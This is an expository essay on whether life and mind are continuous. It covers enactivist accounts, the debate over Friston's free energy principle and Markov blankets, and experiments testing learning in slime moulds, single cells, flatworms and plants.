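Enactivists often sum up their view as the continuity of life and mind. Oest (2024), in *Life-mind continuity*, argues that this phrase covers claims about which things have minds and claims about what minds and living things have in common, and that writers often run them together. Three versions are common:

- All living things have minds. Thompson writes that "Where there is life there is mind". A single living thing without a mind would refute this.
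- Only living things have minds, though some living things may not. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called this weak continuity in 1994. A robot with a mind would refute it, unless the robot were also alive.
- Mind and life share an organisation, and the properties that make something a mind are an enriched version of those that make something alive. Godfrey-Smith called this strong continuity.

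Thompson accepts all three, but the claim that life and mind share an organisation does not settle which organisms have minds, because it leaves open how much enrichment a mind needs. Even if only living things have minds, that would not prove that life and mind share an organisation, since evolution might be the only process that has built minds so far.

The philosopher Andy Clark formulates strong continuity differently, saying that it would be true if the concepts needed to understand life, such as self-organisation, were also central to understanding the mind. Oest points out that this could hold without any enrichment. The concept of feedback, for example, helps to explain both thermostats and economies, but an economy is not an enriched thermostat. Supporters of the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how systems maintain themselves, also claim strong continuity, often in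 terms of shared concepts.

Critics object that the claim that all living things have minds is true only by definition. If cognition is sense-making, and living involves sense-making, no observation of a bacterium could show that it lacks cognition. Oest describes Fred Keijzer's proposal to instead treat cognition as a scientific term that researchers revise as they learn what organisms do.

Adaptivity seems to answer the objection, because an experimenter can check whether a cell corrects its course, and a self-producing system might fail the test. But Thompson later made adaptivity a requirement for life as well, so nothing that fails the test can count as alive. Enactivists also disagree about whether sense-making is sufficient for cognition. Oest reports that Di Paolo and Tom Froese have argued that it is not, and that cognition requires a nervous system. Neither side disputes what bacteria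 do, so the disagreement is mostly about which systems to call cognitive. The claim about shared organisation is more informative because it does not depend on that choice.

### Meaning without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed radical enactivism, most fully in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and a later book. They agree with other enactivists that basic cognition is activity and does not involve representations, but they think others go too far when they describe bacteria as interpreting their surroundings or creating meaning. For Hutto and Myin, such meaning requires content, and content requires conditions under which something is true or accurate. For example, the sentence "there is sugar ahead" has content because it can be false.

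Correlation does not supply such conditions, so Hutto and Myin conclude that simple organisms have no content, which arises only with shared practices such as language. They still regard a bacterium as directed at sugar, because natural selection favoured ancestors that responded to it.

Enactivists can reply that sense-making was never meant to involve truth. Sugar can be good for a bacterium even if none of the bacterium's states can be true or false. When *E. coli* swims towards MeAsp, its behaviour fails to feed it, but this doesn't require that anything in the bacterium be false. If "meaning" refers only to being good or bad for the organism, much of the dispute is about vocabulary. Hutto and Myin are still right that "interpretation" suggests more than this.

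Di Paolo disagrees with Hutto and Myin about why a bacterium is directed at anything. Hutto and Myin appeal to natural selection, so their account, like other selection-based accounts of meaning, leaves out newly synthesised cells. Di Paolo's account depends on what a cell does now, which seems a better basis for saying that food matters to a newly synthesised cell.

### Purposes in a theory without purposes

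Maturana and Varela's 1972 essay described living systems as purposeless. In *Living systems*, Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward argue that this original theory is consistent, but that the branch of enactivism that gives autopoiesis a central place, including Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo, is not. In the original theory, a closed network compensates for disturbances but is not aimed at anything outside itself. These enactivists keep the closure but add that the organism is directed at its environment, where it seeks food and avoids danger. Villalobos and Ward think this directedness conflicts with closure.

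In a later paper, Villalobos and Ward trace the change to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people can recognise concern for survival in other organisms because they know it from their own lives. Villalobos and Ward call this anthropomorphism and warn that it puts enactivism at odds with cognitive science. *Life, sense-making, and subjectivity* (2024) defends the reliance on experience. It argues that enactivists need phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view, to count the simplest organisms as cognitive.

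This makes the case for bacterial minds depend on an analogy that a sceptic need not accept. Adaptivity is a more modest basis for talking about purposes, because anyone can observe whether a cell turns back as it nears the limits of its viability. But such observations show only that something is better or worse for the cell's survival, just as a leak makes a roof worse at keeping out rain. They don't show that anything is better or worse from the cell's own point of view, which is what enactivists mean by concern.

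### From bacteria to language

Critics also doubt that an account of sugar-seeking can explain language and reasoning. Some of the evidence Thompson uses above the level of the cell comes from movement. If people wag their two index fingers so that one bends as the other straightens, and then speed up, they suddenly switch to bending both at once. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published a model of this in 1985. If φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, then

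dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

When the fingers move together, φ is 0, and when they alternate, φ is half a cycle. Both patterns are stable as long as b/a is greater than 1/4. This ratio falls as the movement speeds up, and once it drops below 1/4, the alternating pattern becomes unstable and the fingers start moving together. The model produces this switch without an internal program to trigger it.

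In this example, everything that matters is present in the fingers and the nervous system at the time. But people can also plan next year's holiday or prove that there is no largest prime number. In 1994 Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry", because they involve things that are absent, nonexistent or abstract, and a system coupled to its present surroundings seems to need something to stand in for them.

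Enactivists reply that people get from metabolism to reasoning in more than one step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Di Paolo and his co-authors distinguish cycles of bodily regulation, of action and perception, and of engagement with other people. Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo give the example of two people who meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then both to the other. Neither wants to keep blocking the other, but the pattern sustains itself for a few moments. Enactivists regard language as a far more elaborate activity of this kind, in which people regulate their interactions together. Hutto and Myin also trace content to social practices.

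Separate cycles also help explain why people act against their own survival. A smoking habit can sustain itself while harming the body, and a hunger striker follows a norm that exists only among people. But this reply weakens the link to metabolism, because the hunger striker's commitment is not a richer form of staying alive. Bacteria and people would then share a type of organisation in which precarious processes support one another. Enactivists have yet to explain a plan or a proof in these terms as exactly as the 1985 equation explains the movement of two fingers.

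## The free energy principle and the dispute over it

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free energy principle first for brains, then for all living things and later for any object that stays distinct from its surroundings. According to the principle, such a system behaves as if it were inferring what is happening outside it from what happens at its boundary. Friston's account offers a single equation for everything from bacteria to human planning, which enactivists lack. Although it is an informational account of life, some supporters see it as the mathematics that enactivism needs. Leading enactivists disagree, and other critics doubt that the mathematics applies to most living things.

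### A statistical boundary

The principle defines a boundary by probabilities and not by what it is made of. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside for anyone who knows the blanket's state. If x stands for the inside, y for the outside and b for the blanket, then

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b).

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, gives the surface of a cell as an example. Suppose sugar can affect a cell's interior only through proteins in the membrane. The interior then correlates with the sugar outside, but someone who knew the exact state of the membrane would learn nothing more about the sugar by examining the interior.

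Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence, and active states, which the outside does not influence. In *E. coli*, the receptors would be sensory states and the flagellar motors active states. The match is imperfect, because enzymes inside the cell adjust the receptors' methylation. In Friston's view, a candle flame has no Markov blanket, because the gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once.

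### Surprise and free energy

The surprise of a blanket state is

−log₂ p(b),

where p(b) is how often a system of this kind is in that state. Surprise in this sense is not a feeling. Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, gives the example of a human body temperature of 45 °C, which has high surprise because a person that hot would probably die. Over a long time, average surprise equals the entropy of the blanket's states. A system that keeps it low therefore stays within a narrow range of states, which is also what Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of viability rewards.

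A cell could calculate its surprise exactly only if it had complete knowledge of its environment. Variational free energy, a quantity from statistics, provides an upper limit that is easier to calculate. Let q(y) be a guess about the outside, expressed as a probability for each possible state. Then

F = −log₂ p(b) + D ≥ −log₂ p(b), with D = Σ q(y) log₂ [ q(y) / p(y | b) ].

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the probabilities that the blanket's state justifies. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise. The same quantity can also be written as

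F = Σ q(y) log₂ [ q(y) / p(y, b) ],

which contains only the guess and the joint probabilities of outside and blanket, known as the generative model. Despite its name, F is a number of bits here and not an amount of energy.

An imaginary bacterium belongs to a kind that is near food 90% of the time, and its sensor is right 90% of the time. The sensor reports no food in 18% of cases. Half of these reports are correct, so after one of them the probability of food is 50%. The level of some protein in the cell represents the estimated probability of food, and it starts at the level for 90%.

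| Event | Guess that food is present | Surprise | D | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reports no food | 90% | 2.474 | 0.531 | 3.005 |
| The protein level adjusts | 50% | 2.474 | 0 | 2.474 |
| The cell swims on, and the sensor reports food | 50% | 0.286 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| The protein level adjusts again | 98.8% | 0.286 | 0 | 0.286 |

Adjusting the guess removes the mismatch but cannot change the surprise. Swimming can change the surprise because it changes the sensor's reading. Friston and his colleagues call the adjustment perception and the whole process active inference.

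The example works only because I assumed that this kind of cell is usually near food. If it were near food 10% of the time, a report of food would be more surprising than a report of none, and the cell would lower its surprise by staying hungry. The probabilities therefore act as preferences, and the modeller supplies them. Enactivists want to explain why food is good for the cell in the first place.

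### Why lasting systems would fit the description

Friston had earlier argued that a system would drift into ever more varied states and cease to exist if it did not minimise free energy. He found this somewhat tautological and reversed the argument in 2013, claiming that any system that exists and has a Markov blanket will appear to minimise free energy.

The argument assumes that the system is ergodic, meaning that the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed probability p(z). Random disturbances constantly scatter the system's states, so something must keep returning it to the common ones. A standard result from statistical physics describes this average movement:

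f(z) = (Q − Γ) ∇[ −log p(z) ].

∇ gives the direction of steepest increase, and Γ is the strength of the random disturbances. The Γ term moves the system towards more probable states, while the Q term, called solenoidal flow, moves it among states of equal probability. Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path.

Internal and active states do not respond to the outside directly, so their average movement can depend only on what is typical of the outside given the blanket's state. A statistician would calculate the same probability, p(y | b), to infer the outside. An observer can therefore interpret the internal states as encoding a guess about the outside that is as close as possible to p(y | b). Friston writes only that the system will "appear to" infer.

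### A simulated primordial soup

Friston illustrated the idea with a simulation of 128 subsystems, which one can picture as large molecules. Each had a position, a velocity and three electrochemical states that varied chaotically. Subsystems affected one another only at short range. They repelled each other strongly when very close and attracted each other weakly if their states matched. Another force pulled them all towards the centre. Friston also prevented a randomly chosen third of them from influencing the others electrochemically.

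After 2,048 simulated seconds, the subsystems had gathered into a restless cluster. Friston built a network of which ones had come within range of each other during the last 256 seconds, treated the eight most densely connected as the inside, and calculated their Markov blanket. The blanket surrounded the eight, and its active subsystems lay beneath its sensory ones, which reminded Friston of the internal skeleton that supports a cell's membrane. The subsystems that could not influence others had moved to the edge of the cluster.

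He then checked whether electrochemical activity on the inside predicted movement on the outside. For comparison, he reversed the outside movements in time, which destroys any real relationship. Five of the 82 external subsystems had a stronger statistical link to the inside than any in the reversed data. Friston gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but by my calculation that is the probability of six or more, and the probability of five or more is about 0.0034. Both figures assume 82 independent tests, although the subsystems influenced one another.

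In the last experiment, Friston stopped the active, sensory or internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours electrochemically. The intact cluster kept its arrangement for another 512 seconds, but all three altered versions fell apart. He concluded that ergodic systems with a Markov blanket almost inevitably show lifelike behaviour, including a simple form of autopoiesis.

The last claim is the weakest. The same 128 subsystems exist throughout, and none makes another, whereas the catalysts in the 1974 model of Maturana, Varela and Uribe at least produce the links that form their boundary. Friston acknowledged that the soup is far from a real cell. He also noted that a petrified stone has low entropy, and suggested that living things differ because they move through many states but keep returning to a limited set.

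### The case for joining the principle to enactivism

In 2017 the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff and the cognitive scientist Tom Froese used the principle to argue that life and mind are continuous. Piekarski (2021) sets out their reasoning in *Spór o ciągłość życia i umysłu* ("The dispute over the continuity of life and mind"). They adopted Hutto and Myin's view that basic minds have no content. Mutual information, which measures correlation, fits this view because a correlation can't be true or false. An organism that acts to keep its uncertainty low also maintains the statistical boundary between itself and its environment, and Kirchhoff and Froese identified this with the enactive idea of autonomy. A thermostat works well or badly only relative to its designer's purposes, but an organism's standards come from maintaining itself.

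In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) extended the account by arguing that every living system has a Markov blanket and that smaller blankets can assemble into larger ones. An animal's blanket would then contain the blankets of its cells. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* examines how this could happen and which prior beliefs the parts would need.

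Kirchhoff and Froese also thought the principle covers too much. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step because each moves the beam slightly. One could call the beam a Markov blanket and interpret each clock as inferring the other's position. Kirchhoff and Froese therefore proposed using enactive ideas such as adaptivity to decide which systems that minimise free energy have minds.

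Piekarski objects that mutual information is too weak to support continuity between life and mind, since smoke and thermometers also carry it. He argues that explaining life and mind requires semantic information. His criticism of mutual information is right, but it does not show that simple organisms need content in Hutto and Myin's sense. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic information would distinguish a bacterium from smoke without requiring such content. Kirchhoff and Froese could also reply that an organism differs from a thermometer because it maintains itself, not because of the information it carries.

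### The case against

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argued in 2022 that the two theories conflict at a deeper level. They first disputed Friston's claim that his systems are autopoietic. Friston had relied on persistence and structural integrity, but a crystal has both and does not keep producing the processes that made it. His mathematics assumes a Markov blanket, whereas a cell has to produce its membrane. Many of the processes that keep a cell distinct also happen away from its surface. For example, bacteria have an internal defence system, CRISPR, that cuts up the DNA of invading viruses.

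Enactivists object mainly to how the free energy principle treats time. It models an organism as a system in a steady state, which can keep moving while the probability of each state stays the same. Enactivists describe life as "laying down a path in walking", meaning that an organism's history changes what it can do next. Someone who learns to drive can do things they couldn't do before. Adaptivity also involves this kind of change, because an adaptive cell avoids breakdown by changing how it responds to its surroundings.

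Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer considered two ways of keeping the steady-state assumption. The first treats a whole life as a single steady state with switches between activities. The proportion of time spent on each activity would then have to be fixed, which may suit routines but not new skills. The second assumes only temporary steady states, but then the theory would not explain the transitions between them, and enactivists think much of the interest lies in those transitions.

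They also pointed out that heat, gravity and radiation affect a cell's interior whether or not its membrane responds to them. More generally, the environment physically changes organisms as well as informing them. A drink of water, for example, relieves thirst by changing the body. They judged the objection about history to be a real incompatibility, at least for the principle as it stood, but thought the conflict over blankets was less serious because different definitions of "inside" and "outside" might resolve it.

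Bogotá defends a combination of the two theories. One version of the principle assigns probabilities to whole paths through time instead of to states, and it does not assume a steady state. He argues that it can model adaptive behaviour as free energy minimisation. This answers the narrower objection about fixed probabilities. But this version also begins by dividing the world with a Markov blanket, so it does not explain where the boundary comes from. It is also unclear whether this version can describe an organism that acquires new variables, as a caterpillar does when it grows wings.

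### Blankets in the model and in the world

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that writers on the free energy principle use the term "Markov blanket" in two incompatible ways. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a property of diagrams that show how variables depend on one another. Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate these diagrams with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The Markov blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge, because knowing all four makes every other variable irrelevant to whether something moved. These four variables do not form a physical boundary.

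Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets of this kind Pearl blankets, and use "Friston blanket" for a blanket that is supposed to be a real boundary, such as the edge of an organism or a mind. They accept that Friston blankets may be worth investigating, but only with additional philosophical assumptions, which the success of Pearl's mathematics does not justify.

Their criticism also applies to the simulated soup. The blanket depended on which subsystems Friston labelled as internal. Bruineberg and colleagues note that he also built the network from electrochemical influences and left out the physical forces without explaining why. Since the subsystems interact only at short range, it isn't surprising that the neighbours of a dense group form a ring around it.

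The journal published *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* with 35 commentaries. In one, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) welcome the distinction but prefer a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. A continuum is reasonable because a model's variables can match a physical boundary more or less closely, but each claim about a real boundary still needs its own evidence.

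### How few systems meet the conditions

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested the principle's assumptions on the simplest suitable systems, in which all influences are weak and proportional to their causes. They found that the assumptions hold only for a narrow range of these systems.

One problem is that a physical interface does not guarantee a Markov blanket. Suppose a burst of attractant reached a bacterium a few seconds ago. The receptors may have returned to their usual activity while the methylation level and the water outside both retain traces of the burst. Someone who knew the receptors' present activity could then still learn something about the water from the methylation level. The receptors' present state does not screen off the effects of their past states, and this will often be true of a cell with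 a memory.

Another condition is that no solenoidal flow links the outside, the inside and the two parts of the blanket. Aguilera and colleagues found that, with weak influences, this requires each link between them to be equally strong in both directions. But the principle's definitions rule out any influence of the outside on the active states. The active states could therefore have no direct effect on the outside, and for the same reason the sensory states could have none on the inside. This is a poor description of *E. coli*, whose motors push against the water and whose receptors control the chemistry inside the cell.

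Aguilera and colleagues also examined systems that do meet these conditions. For these, the principle describes the average movement over all occasions when the blanket is in a given state. Two bacteria with identical receptor states may have reached them by different routes and be about to do different things, and the average may describe neither bacterium. In one of the paper's examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average movement leads away from it. The critics connect this to enactivism, because the average leaves out the history that enactivists consider essential.

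These results do not rule out that strongly coupled or more complicated systems fit better. Aguilera and colleagues doubt that they do, because stronger influences generally add correlations between inside and outside.

### What the principle's defenders now claim

Friston and his colleagues have responded partly by claiming less. In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, they stipulate that a "thing" is something with a Markov blanket. According to Aguilera and colleagues, they also hold in that paper that a system's dynamics can be interpreted as inference only on average. This lets them avoid claiming that any particular cell follows the free energy gradient from moment to moment, but they also say less about what that cell will do.

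*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes the principle as almost tautological and, as a mathematical statement, not falsifiable. It compares the principle to Hamilton's principle of least action, which provides what is needed to simulate the path of a particular ball but does not explain how to throw one. Whether the free energy principle's assumptions fit a given class of real systems remains an empirical question. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats this position.

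To predict the ball's path, a physicist also needs its mass and the forces on it, and can measure both. A biologist predicting how *E. coli* swims would need a generative model, including the states the bacterium is supposed to prefer. If the prediction failed, the biologist could replace the model and keep the free energy principle. An experiment can therefore support a particular model of a bacterium, but it gives little support to the general claim that living things persist by inference.

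## Learning and decision-making without neurons

The informational and enactive accounts both imply that an organism can be cognitive without a brain. The term "basal cognition" covers sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in organisms or tissues that lack a nervous system. *E. coli* keeps a chemical record of the last few seconds, but learning usually means a longer-lasting change in an individual's behaviour caused by its own experience. Researchers have looked for such changes in single cells and plants, and for memories in flatworms that have regrown their heads.

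### Slime moulds on bitter bridges

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over several square metres. It creeps towards food by extending parts of itself, and it avoids bitter substances such as quinine. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) tested it for habituation, a gradual decline in the response to a repeated stimulus. To count as habituation, the decline must not result from fatigue or a general loss of sensitivity, and the response must recover once the stimulus stops.

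Once a day for five days, each slime mould had to cross a short bridge of agar gel to reach fresh food. The bridge was plain for 200 of them, contained quinine for 140 and contained caffeine for 70. On the first day, slime moulds with a plain bridge moved onto it after an hour and took about another hour to cross. Those with quinine waited two and a half hours and took four hours to cross, using a very narrow extension. Those with caffeine waited almost five hours but then crossed at normal speed.

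The avoidance faded day by day. On the sixth day, the trained slime moulds put out extensions as large and rounded as those on plain agar, although the quinine group still crossed somewhat more slowly. Half of the control group then met quinine or caffeine for the first time and avoided it strongly. Trained slime moulds also strongly avoided the bitter substance they had not been trained on, so fatigue cannot explain why their avoidance had faded. After two days of plain bridges, the response to quinine had returned fully and the response to caffeine partly.

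A change confined to the quinine receptors would also pass these tests. Boisseau and colleagues suggest that habituation in *Physarum* happens at its primary sensors rather than centrally. This habituation lasts at least from one day to the next, whereas *E. coli* adapts within seconds, but lasting longer does not necessarily make it a different kind of memory.

One possible explanation is that the cell absorbs the quinine and the stored quinine is the memory. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network*, which repeated the quinine experiment, cites evidence that the uptake and retention of the substance are closely involved. It also reports that the network of tubes inside the slime mould changed from a branching tree to a mesh during training. Disrupting the network after training affected the learned behaviour, so stored quinine may not be the whole explanation.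 Absorption would help to explain a result in *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms* (Vogel and Dussutour, 2016). When habituated slime moulds fused with untrained ones, the combined cell was also less averse to the repellent, even if most of it came from untrained cells. This happened only if the cells stayed fused for long enough, as one would expect if a substance has to spread.

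Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, showed how little chemistry habituation may require. Their model divides the cell into a front and a rear. A substance that makes the cell contract creates a pressure in each part, p_f and p_r, and the cell advances at a speed proportional to p_r − p_f. On a plain bridge,

dp_f/dt = d(p_r − p_f) − a·p_f + g_f

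dp_r/dt = r·d(p_f − p_r) − a·p_r + g_r,

where d is the rate at which the substance spreads between the two parts, r is the ratio of their volumes, a is the rate at which the substance breaks down, and g_f and g_r are the rates at which the two parts make it. Quinine changes the production and breakdown rates at the front only.

If quinine raises production at the front, the cell slows down and some of the extra substance spreads to the rear. After the crossing, the excess evens out between the two parts and slowly fades. An equal excess in both parts cancels out in p_r − p_f, so it makes no difference on a plain bridge. But if quinine also makes the substance break down faster at the front, the excess can speed up the next quinine crossing, because the rear keeps its excess for longer and pushes harder. Two days on plain bridges are enough for the excess to disappear.

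The fitted model reproduced the decline, the recovery and the unchanged speed on plain bridges. Its typical error was 0.9 hours, which is large when crossings take between one and four hours. Nishi and colleagues also chose the parameters to fit the same data, so they showed that two concentrations can be enough but not that the cell works this way. The model has only one kind of repellent, and its stored excess would help the cell cross any bridge whose repellent acted on the front in the same way. Quinine-trained slime moulds, however, still avoided caffeine, which absorbed quinine explains more easily. Simple chemistry can therefore account for habituation in *Physarum*, but researchers have not yet established the specific mechanism.

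Slime moulds also find short routes through mazes. In Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, the explanation is that the tubes behave like a network of electrical resistors. Moving fluid through a tube costs energy in proportion to

(L/D)·Q²,

where L is the tube's length, D is its conductivity and Q is the flow. If two equally conductive tubes connect the same pieces of food and one is twice as long, the shorter tube carries twice the flow. Tubes that carry more flow thicken, so the shorter one gains a growing advantage and the longer one eventually withers. Solé and colleagues point out that the organism does not compute the best route internally "in any representational sense". The route emerges because each tube responds to its own flow, within walls that the experimenter has built.

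### A single cell with several ways to escape

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled organism that lives in water, anchors itself to debris and sweeps food into its mouth with tiny hairs called cilia. In 1906 the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that it typically responds to repeated irritation by bending away, then reversing its cilia, then contracting into its base, and finally detaching and swimming off. Other scientists dismissed this after a failed replication in 1967, but the replication had used a related species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which tends to swim freely and left as soon as the irritation began.

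Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated the work with the right species. Jennings had used carmine powder, but it rarely provoked a reaction when they tried it, so they squirted plastic beads at the cells instead and filmed them. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or altered their cilia. Including cells that did not detach, 44 both contracted and showed one of these milder responses, and 40 of those showed the milder response first. Individual cells varied a great deal, and few went through the whole sequence.

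Dexter and colleagues interpret this as a cell that "changes its mind" about how to respond. Their data on the last step suggest something simpler. Suppose a cell detaches with probability p after each contraction, whatever has happened before. The share of cells still attached after k contractions is then (1 − p)^k. The measured share fell approximately as e^(−0.689k), which gives

p = 1 − e^(−0.689) = 0.50.

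The cells therefore behaved as if they tossed a fair coin after every contraction, regardless of how many times they had already contracted. At least one cell did not fit this pattern. It contracted 20 times after a single squirt and stayed attached, which would happen about once in a million attempts with a fair coin.

The earlier steps seem to need some memory, because a cell that has already bent away responds differently to the next squirt. But the bead suspension also contained sodium azide, a poison. If azide built up around the cell, a cell that reacted only to the current dose could go through the same sequence without any memory. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule this out. They also timed the squirts by watching each cell and set no fixed control period. In the recordings made before the first squirt, cells showed one of the four behaviours in 10 of 70 cases,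 so the behaviours were at least much rarer without beads.

The mechanism is unknown. The most likely candidates are the scaffolding beneath the cell's membrane and the membrane itself, which has ion channels and produces electrical pulses much like those of neurons. An experiment could separate the effect of memory from that of dose by keeping the amount of azide constant while varying the number of earlier squirts.

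### Flatworms that regrow their heads

Planarians are flatworms with a true brain, and a piece of tail can grow into a complete worm with a new head. In 1959 James McConnell and colleagues reported that worms regrown from the tails of trained animals remembered their training. Other laboratories could not always reproduce such findings, and most researchers abandoned the subject.

Shomrat and Levin (2013), in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, used computer tracking to test long-term memory in planarians. They kept and fed worms for ten days in dishes with a rough floor, while control worms lived in smooth dishes. They then put each worm in a rough dish with a spot of liver under a bright light, which planarians avoid, and measured how long the worm took to settle in the lit area for three minutes. They assumed that a worm in a familiar place starts feeding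 sooner.

| Worms tested | Median time, rough-dish group | Median time, control group | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, after 4 days | 6.6 min | 8.3 min | Yes |
| Intact, after 12–15 days | 5.0 min | 7.0 min | Yes |
| With regrown heads | 10.2 min | 10.3 min | No |
| With regrown heads, after one reminder meal in a rough dish | 7.2 min | 8.3 min | Yes (p = 0.027) |

Both groups in the last row received the reminder meal, so the difference between them should come from what happened before decapitation. Shomrat and Levin conclude that some memory survived outside the brain and shaped the new brain. The evidence is thin because the effect appeared only in the second version of the test, and the p-value counts only differences in the predicted direction. Counting both directions would roughly double it to 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A second measure, the share of worms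 that settled within eight minutes, gave a somewhat stronger result (79.5% against 64.5%).

Even a firm result would not show memory without neurons, because a headless worm still has nerves. Shomrat and Levin could not rule out that changes in those nerves stored the memory. They suggest that chemical marks on DNA or changes in stem cells might carry it, but they tested neither idea.

Recent work has weakened some of the field's early evidence. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, repeated a 1960s experiment in which planarians learned to contract in response to a light that was followed by an electric shock. Twelve worms received paired light and shock, and another twelve received them at unrelated times. In the original study, the number of responses to the light rose by 1.4 with each block of trials. In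 the new one, it fell by 0.02. Different stimuli, a second species and automatic video analysis did not change the outcome. The scoring was also unreliable. In trials where at least one of two observers saw a contraction, the two agreed only 22% of the time.

The result from Kelso and colleagues makes the older reports poor support for memory that survives decapitation. However, they do not conclude that planarians cannot learn, and they tested neither decapitated worms nor the rough-dish task. In *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria*, each trained group contained only six worms before the researchers cut them in two, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Shomrat and Levin found.

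### Peas, fans and blue light

Habituation involves one stimulus, whereas in associative learning an organism comes to treat one stimulus as a sign of another, as Pavlov's dogs did with a sound that preceded their food. *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) reported associative learning in pea seedlings, which grow towards blue light.

Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew into one arm, and blue light followed. The light came from the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and from the opposite arm for others, and it changed sides between sessions. On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, the researchers switched on only the fan, placed so that it predicted light from the arm opposite the one last lit. Of the 26 seedlings in this test, about 65% grew into the arm where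 the fan predicted light. All 19 control seedlings, which had no fan that day, grew into the arm that was last lit.

The groups clearly differ, but the fan may merely have disrupted the seedlings' growth towards the last light. In that case, about half would end up in each arm, and at least 17 of 26 would grow into the predicted arm about 8% of the time by chance alone. In a second experiment, most seedlings again followed the fan, but only if they were trained during their day.

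*Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020) repeated the experiment with more plants and an observer who did not know which treatment each plant had received. The fan made no significant difference in either arrangement. However, the control plants grew towards the last light only slightly more often than chance. Markel also used a different variety of pea and excluded about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

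The original team, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that a plant can't learn to use a cue for light if light itself does not reliably direct its growth. They suspected that light had leaked between the tubes in Markel's small growth cabinet. Markel (2020) answered in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* that differences between the set-ups could not account for the failure to find learning.

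The original team is right that Markel's experiment is a poor test of learning, but their result still has no independent support, and they have only conjectured a mechanism. According to *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, an earlier review found that nobody had replicated any of the positive reports of associative learning in plants.

Newer plant experiments use other measures, such as gene activity. In *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, researchers exposed tomatoes to ultrasound and drought together. Days later, one stimulus alone set off the gene activity that normally follows the other. Because stress can make a plant more sensitive in general, this counts as association only if plants that receive the two stimuli at unrelated times do not react in the same way.

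In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) repeatedly gave mimosa plants two days with light followed by one without. After some weeks, the plants moved more in the dark hours before a day on which light was due. The researchers then changed the length of the days to test whether the plants were tracking elapsed time or the number of light periods, and concluded that it was the number. A substance that builds up with each light period and runs down in the dark could in principle produce the same behavior.

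### The quarrel over the word

Pamela Lyon, a philosopher of biology, and Michael Levin, the biologist behind the flatworm study, count an organism as cognitive if it senses, remembers and chooses to meet its own needs. By this standard, both *Physarum* and *E. coli* are cognitive. The philosopher Fred Adams and others also require a cognitive state to have content of its own, meaning that it is about something whether or not anyone interprets it. The height of the liquid in a thermometer means "fever" only because people read it that way, whereas a person's belief that a child has a fever is about the child even if no one interprets it.

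Solé and colleagues, who include Levin, describe the wider disagreement as one between continuous and discontinuous views. On the continuous view, cells have simple forms of the feedback, memory and learning found in brains, and reasoning differs from chemotaxis in degree and organisation. On the discontinuous view, cognition begins only with a particular structure or ability, such as a nervous system or internal representation. Supporters of the discontinuous view worry that looser definitions cover anything that responds to its surroundings. Critics of enactivism often make the same complaint.

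Solé and colleagues try to avoid the choice by defining cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. They then place systems in a space with several dimensions, which for systems without neurons are spatial, computational and developmental complexity. The systems form clusters with large gaps between them, which they attribute to evolutionary history, physical limits and the limits of engineering. But the positions are relative judgements, not measurements, and a gap does not show a difference in kind, because evolution may never have produced the intermediate forms.

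Finding a simple chemical cause does not settle the matter against Lyon and Levin, because the standard laboratory example of habituation has one too. The sea slug *Aplysia* stops withdrawing its gill after repeated touches because signals between its neurons weaken, and biologists still call this learning. If quinine stored in a slime mould is too simple to count as cognition, the sea slug's weakened reflex may be too. Adams's requirement therefore does not obviously separate organisms with neurons from those without.

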